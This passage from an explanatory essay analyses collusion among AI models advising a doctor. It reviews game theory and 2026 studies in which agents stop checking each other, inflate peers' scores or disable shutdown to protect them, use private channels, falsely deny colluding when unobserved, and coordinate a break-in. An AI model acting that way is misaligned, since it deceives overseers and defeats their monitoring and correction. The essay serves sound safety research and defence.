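This kind of collusion does not increase the loss that the theorem allows. This is true even if the doctor never discovers the agreement, because the argument relies only on comparing outcomes.

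In the original two-drug example, the providers' combined payoff falls by two points for every point the doctor loses. If the models agreed to choose drugs by the patient's birth month, each provider would average 2.5 points, compared with 5.25 if the models were honest, so neither provider would want the agreement.

That agreement made sense earlier because the doctor might otherwise have prescribed neither drug, and both sponsors preferred a sale to no sale. With this third option, the average of the sponsors' payoffs exceeds the doctor's by 2.5 points if she prescribes either drug and equals hers if she prescribes neither. The smallest possible ε is then 1.25, so she could lose up to 2.5 points. If both drugs leave patients 2 points worse off than no treatment, the sponsors gain half a point each on average by taking turns to sell one. If the drugs leave patients 3 points worse off, they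 no longer gain by colluding. Here ε comes entirely from the interest the sponsors share against the doctor.

The protection can fail when some informants gain at another's expense. Suppose two providers each gain 5 points when the doctor prescribes drug A, and an insurer gains 1 point when she prescribes drug B, a generic. The market is exactly aligned, with weights of one-twelfth on each of the first two and five-sixths on the insurer. It is an equilibrium for the first two to report d (how much better drug A is) honestly while the insurer's model reveals nothing, because no provider acting alone can keep the truth from the doctor.

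But the first two can switch together to recommending drug A for patients with d = 8, 3 and −3. Each then gains half a point per patient on average, while the insurer loses 1 point and the doctor loses 0.75. The insurer could fix this by deploying an honest model, but some patients would get the wrong drug until it did.

Side payments can hurt the doctor even with two providers. Suppose provider A gains 8 points from selling its drug and provider B gains 1 point from selling its own. The market is exactly aligned with weights of one-ninth on A and eight-ninths on B. If a patient with d = −3 gets drug A instead of drug B, provider A gains 5 points overall and provider B loses 4. If A pays B 4.5 points, both providers end up half a point better off and the doctor ends up 3 points worse off.

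When colluders can pay each other, they maximise the unweighted sum of their payoffs, as in Laffont and Martimort's model. If all the providers can do this, the doctor's guarantee still holds when the market is aligned with equal weights, but it may not when the weights are unequal.

The inequality also covers only what informants gain from the doctor's action. Suppose the hospital will withdraw model B if anyone reveals its latest error, and model A values B's survival at 4 points. Correcting the error would help the patient by 3 points, and model A cares about the patient as much as the doctor does. Model A will still keep quiet, because speaking up would lose it 4 points and gain it only 3. The doctor therefore loses those 3 points even if the market is perfectly aligned on every prescription.

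### Drexler's case that collusion can be avoided

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems far more capable than they are, even if they could not trust any single system. Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent the collusion that many people assume is inevitable. They can use many systems with different training, knowledge and goals, and limit how those systems communicate. Each system should treat every question as new, and one defector should be enough to spoil any agreement to collude.

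Much of this is good engineering anyway. Several systems can propose answers while others look for faults, and each needs only the information for its own task. Drexler restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* and applies it to larger projects, in which separate AI systems propose, criticise, carry out and monitor plans, and people choose between the plans. By these standards, debate between two copies of one model is much more open to collusion, because the copies are few, similar and able to read each other's statements.

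Having more critics helps most when one dissenter is enough to trigger an investigation. If each of ten critics independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a corrupt agreement, the chance that all ten keep to it is only 35%. With thirty critics, the chance falls to 4%. A doctor who follows the majority loses much of this benefit, because the colluders then need only a majority to keep to the agreement.

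One objection is that the critics may not be independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this point about methods for keeping AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. Critics trained on much the same text could likewise share a disposition to collude, though the factual mistakes that leading models share are not evidence of such a disposition.

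Another objection is that systems that reason alike may be able to collude without communicating. In the debate example, a debater might think that its opponent will probably make the same choice it does. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the opponent's, lying has the higher expected payoff once it is more than about 91% sure that they will choose alike. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because one debater's choice does not cause the other's. But a system might still reason this way, especially if it knew that its opponent was a copy. Drexler's proposal to limit what systems know about their circumstances would make such reasoning harder, though a very capable system might infer much about its circumstances from the question itself.

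The hardest objection to answer seems to be that systems with different goals can still share an interest that conflicts with people's. Two systems that disagree about almost everything might both prefer to avoid being shut down, and could cooperate until they had achieved that. Giving them opposing roles does not remove the shared interest. They would have nothing to gain by cooperating only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, and developers do not know how to give systems goals that are so precisely opposed.

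People can try to offer an informant more for revealing collusion than the other colluders offer for its silence. Competition authorities do this by granting leniency to the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues recount that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel whose other members paid heavy fines. They suggest a similar scheme for AI systems, with larger rewards for earlier confessions.

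Such an offer works only if the system expects people to recognise a true confession and keep their promise. Very capable systems might find it easier to predict and trust each other than to trust people. The offer is more credible if the hospital has kept such promises before and the system can support its confession with evidence that people can check, such as the messages in which the models made their agreement.

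## Collusion measured in language models

Pairs of language models can start approving each other's work without checking it, even when nobody asks them to. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested ten models and found that in about 94% of runs, two agents came to accept each other's work without the evidence the rules required. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) then tested ways of ending this behaviour, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to avoid it.

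### How two agents stop checking each other

A run consists of ten episodes, and both agents remember the earlier ones. Each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug, and records an answer.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages about their work, with at most 200 characters in each message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's answer. The rule says that it may accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other agent did.
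4. Each agent learns its reward and whether its verdict was right, then writes a private note that it will see in later episodes.

The logs usually run to thousands of characters, so they never fit into the messages. An agent that follows the rule must therefore reject every time. But the reward doesn't depend on the log. Both agents earn 10 points each time either one correctly judges whether the other's answer was right. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the answers were right 87% of the time, so a blind acceptance earned 8.7 points on average and a rejection earned 1.3. Nearly nine times out of ten, an agent that followed the rule learned that its verdict was wrong.

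Shi and colleagues found two routes from there into collusion, which they define as both agents accepting without the log. Sometimes the agents make an explicit deal. Cahyono quotes a Gemini agent that proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other runs, an agent privately decides that a summary is good enough. Luo and colleagues looked for such decisions in the notes Shi and colleagues published. They found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log.

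The 94% figure counts every run in which both agents accepted at least once. The share of episodes in which both accepted is lower and varies by model, from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on ten of the task sequences. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks correctly and still colluded in 82% of episodes. More capable agents have a stronger incentive to collude in this game, because an agent gains more from accepting blindly when its partner is right more often.

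### Conspiracy or shortcut

Whether this behaviour counts as collusion is debatable. The agents faced a rule they could not satisfy, and their messages contained summaries of real work. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation. People would probably accept a summary too if they had to read a file before approving a colleague's report and the file was too large to send.

Two of Cahyono's side experiments with the model GPT-6-Luna support this view. In one, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and the agent's partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully said no. Colluding agents had just accepted most of their partners' work without the log, but they told the auditor the truth all 60 times. In the other, an agent admitted that some of its tests had failed and asked its partner to accept the answer as a favour. The colluding partners accepted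 only 2 of 27 wrong answers.

The shortcut still made the approvals worthless. Luo and colleagues' figures for an untrained Qwen3.6 model imply that its agents accepted 124 of 174 right answers (71%) and 21 of 26 wrong ones (81%), which gives an approval a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. With only 26 wrong answers, the difference from 1 could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the agents approved right answers more readily. A doctor who learned that such a reviewer had approved model A's recommendation should be no more confident in it than before, whatever the reviewer's motives.

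### What ends collusion once it has begun

Cahyono used a version of the game with only two rounds of messages. He saved 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, at the point where both agents in a pair had accepted for the second time. He then resumed each history under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs, so that every comparison started from the same pair with the same past. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log in the next four or five episodes.

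| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New agent replaces one of the pair, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
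| New agent replaces one of the pair, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memory, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In theory, the penalty should have been enough. An agent that accepted without the log could at best break even on that verdict, while a rejection never lost points. But when the penalty came without an explanation, the agents saw only a lower total and had just four episodes to work out why.

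The zeros for replacing one agent reflect only the new agent's behaviour. It always followed the rule once the reward had stopped, so the pair could not collude, but the agent that stayed still accepted without the log in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion was re-established within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent came from a different model.

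Wiping both models' memories ends collusion only if the reward has also stopped. When the reward continued, pairs with no memory of earlier episodes colluded in 12% of the next five episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 16% with Gemini and 79% with DeepSeek. Deleting only part of the memory was unreliable even without a reward. When Cahyono removed the old messages, the private notes or the reasons given for past verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted material.

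The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow, which required no monitor or penalty. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work for one of them to review. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory of colluding never accepted it.

These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the type of task. In a small test with GPT-6-Luna on database questions, telling the agents that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

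Luo and colleagues trained the agents instead of changing their circumstances, using the open model Qwen3.6-27B and 192 six-episode runs. In training, an agent lost a point for accepting without the complete log and lost nothing for rejecting without it. If the log arrived, the agent gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. On new tasks, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. The agents kept their memories and still received feedback after most rejections that the verdict was wrong.

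Training one agent was enough to prevent most mutual approval. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Its untrained partner still accepted without the log 69% of the time.

Luo and colleagues also show why it is hard to get the same result by rewarding accuracy and adding a penalty for approving bad work. Suppose a reviewer without evidence gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. If the work is right 87% of the time, approving everything remains the best policy unless the extra penalty for approving wrong work exceeds about 11 points. If the work is right 95% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 36 points. A reward based on evidence needs no such adjustment, but it requires a rule that software can check. Software can easily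 check that a log arrived, but not that a clinical argument is sound.

When the agents could send complete logs, the trained model did less well. Acceptances without the complete log fell only from 47.5% of verdicts to 33.0%, though nearly two-thirds of those that remained followed a log that was at least 90% complete or differed from the complete one only in formatting.

### Marking a peer whose survival is at stake

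A hospital might ask one model to mark another's answers and withdraw any model that scores badly. If the marker tends to protect other models, it may inflate the score to keep the other model in use. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to.

The supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the tasks. In one, a model marks 20 answers from another AI agent. Under company policy, any agent scoring below a threshold, such as 80%, will be shut down, and the answers are bad enough to fail. In another, an agent's product has made losses for a year and should get a grade of C, which also leads to shutdown. The marker can retrieve a memory of how it and the other agent got on in unrelated games,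 summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports rates of up to 99%, but it measures several kinds of protective behaviour, including disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying a model's files to another server. The 99% is therefore not an estimate of how often models falsify scores. Models were more protective of agents with a good record of cooperation, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

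Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some markers pretended to mark accurately when they believed they were being observed, but altered the scores or secretly saved the other model when they did not. A hospital that announces which marks it will check could therefore get accurate marks in that sample and inflated marks everywhere else.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, perhaps because the provider had changed the model. The study also ran a control in which a low score would get a human employee fired instead of getting an AI agent shut down. Across four models, the markers protected the person about as much as the agent.

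This control makes the results look less like loyalty among AI systems and more like reluctance to give a bad mark that will hurt somebody. The hospital gets a false report either way, but the second explanation suggests the simple precaution of removing the other model's name, any history between the two models and the consequences of a low score from what the marker sees.

### Private channels and secret tools

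The agents in these experiments had no private way to plan together. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared teams in which two members could talk without the others seeing to teams with no private channel. The teams worked on shared problems, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals. In some runs, the researchers also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

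A judge model rated the team's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. A second measure, calculated from the known payoffs, was the pair's advantage, meaning how much closer its members came to their best possible results than their teammates came to theirs. The table shows how many of the 19 models scored higher with the private channel than without it.

| | Pair's advantage rose | Judge's rating rose by at least 1 point |
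|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and an instruction to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The instruction clearly had an effect, but the first row is weak evidence that a private channel alone leads to collusion. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show some increase by chance, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also point out that a private channel lets the pair communicate more, which could help them even if they were not trying to exploit the others.

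Some agents colluded only "on paper": they planned in their messages to exploit the team, but their actions did not exploit it. Across the models, the judge's ratings were almost unrelated to the pair's advantage. A plan could also fail because the pair lacked the power to carry it out. In the hospital problem, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while pairs of ordinary departments often did not. Anyone who relied only on the messages would accuse some pairs that did no harm and overlook others that were harmful.

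In another test, several agents repeated the same false claim, for example that a colleague was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim generally rose in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. Each additional agent, like a follower of Goldman's guru, added no evidence but was still persuasive. The team's overall schedule suffered less than the accuracy of its beliefs. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel and verifying claims both significantly reduced collusion.

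*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) examined whether models would collude when given the opportunity. In the main test, four models play a card game in which they bluff and challenge each other's claims. One player is offered either a private channel to another player or secret strategic hints for both of them. The player is told plainly that this is unfair to the others, and refusing carries no penalty.

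Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but their refusals depended on the wording, as these acceptance rates for the private channel show.

| Description of the channel | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair to others | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Private, with no mention of unfairness | 100% | 58% | 100% |
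| Raises ethical concerns about using it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ethical wording worked almost as well on the other large models, but three of the four smallest models still accepted at least 55% of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints from 100% to 14%, but the model still accepted every private channel. A hospital that tests whether a model will collude should describe the opportunity neutrally, because anyone trying to recruit the model would have no reason to call the arrangement unfair.

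A model willing to collude did not always form an alliance, because its chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every private channel but formed an alliance only 30% of the time, since it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every invitation. With the secret hints, it formed one only 3% of the time. This supports Drexler's advice to use varied systems, at least where collusion needs everyone's consent.

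Alliances that did form could be very effective. In Zeng and Rudzicz's study of play among four small open models, colluding players with a private channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% without one, and their average score tripled. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their partners no longer exposed them. About three-quarters of their messages included promises not to challenge each other. A similar pact between two debaters would remove the criticism that a judge depends on.

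Other experiments have shown that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so an innocent transcript does not rule out coordination.

### Asking models whether they colluded

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested four newer models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all accepted every neutrally worded offer of a private channel when the prompt didn't mention observation. The researchers then asked models that had accepted one of the secret tools whether they had done so. In some prompts, the researchers said the observer could check the record of the decision, and in others they said the observer would see only the model's own report.

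The models falsely denied it in 72 of 456 answers. Zeng and Rudzicz's rates imply that 70 of these denials came when the observer could not check the record, and only 2 when the observer could. For the private channel, with no check and no penalty for admitting it, the models differed widely:

| Model | False denials |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% |

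Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting tools that were open to every player, so its denials do not show that it was hiding something it considered wrong. The two OpenAI models denied accepting tools only when the tools were secret. In Cahyono's audit, by contrast, GPT-6-Luna never lied to protect its partner. The audit used different models and questions, but its message limit may also have discouraged lying by making the true answer obvious.

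A doctor should therefore give little weight to a model's assurance that it has not coordinated with another. She is more likely to get a true answer if the hospital keeps its own records and tells the model so. But telling a model that it is being observed can make a test misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every secret tool when the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one who could not see its decision, so that test would be a poor guide to how it behaves when the prompt doesn't mention one.

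### From co-workers to advisers

None of these experiments tested rival sponsored models advising the same person. Most of the agents were colleagues or players who could exchange messages and remember what had happened. In Shi and colleagues' game, they also shared a reward that favoured approval. A doctor who questions two models separately keeps them from exchanging messages or building a shared history, and the models' sponsors may want opposite prescriptions. The 94% rate therefore does not estimate how often her advisers would collude.

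Cahyono tried to extend his tests to two simulated markets, where the agents' interests would have been closer to those of rival sponsors. The results were unusable because new agents did not compete, so there was no honest behaviour to compare with collusion.

Real systems can face pressures similar to those created by the impossible rule in the original game. Luo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a software repository as a message board and coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that the agents were trying to get credit for tasks that could not be solved. These agents could run software, which gave them far more ways to make contact than a model that only answers a doctor's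 questions. Still, the incident shows that putting models in separate sessions does not guarantee that they cannot communicate.

The results apply best to setups where one model reviews another's advice. Suppose model A's recommendations are right 95% of the time, and the hospital tells a reviewing model after each case whether its verdict was correct. A reviewer that approves everything will be right 95% of the time without checking anything. If it remembers this feedback, it has the same incentive as the agents in Shi and colleagues' game. The hospital could instead require the reviewer to cite the trial or patient record behind each approval, and use software to confirm that it opened the document. The hospital must also give the reviewer access to everything it is supposed to check.

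The hospital can test such a reviewer much as Cahyono tested his colluding agents, by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong. If the reviewer approves 96% of good recommendations and 24% of the planted ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4. If it approves 96% of both, the ratio is 1 and the review is useless, whether the cause is collusion, leniency or ignorance. The planted errors must look like ordinary cases, or the reviewer may be careful only with them. They should also include errors that would benefit a sponsor, since a reviewer could catch every random mistake and still approve those.
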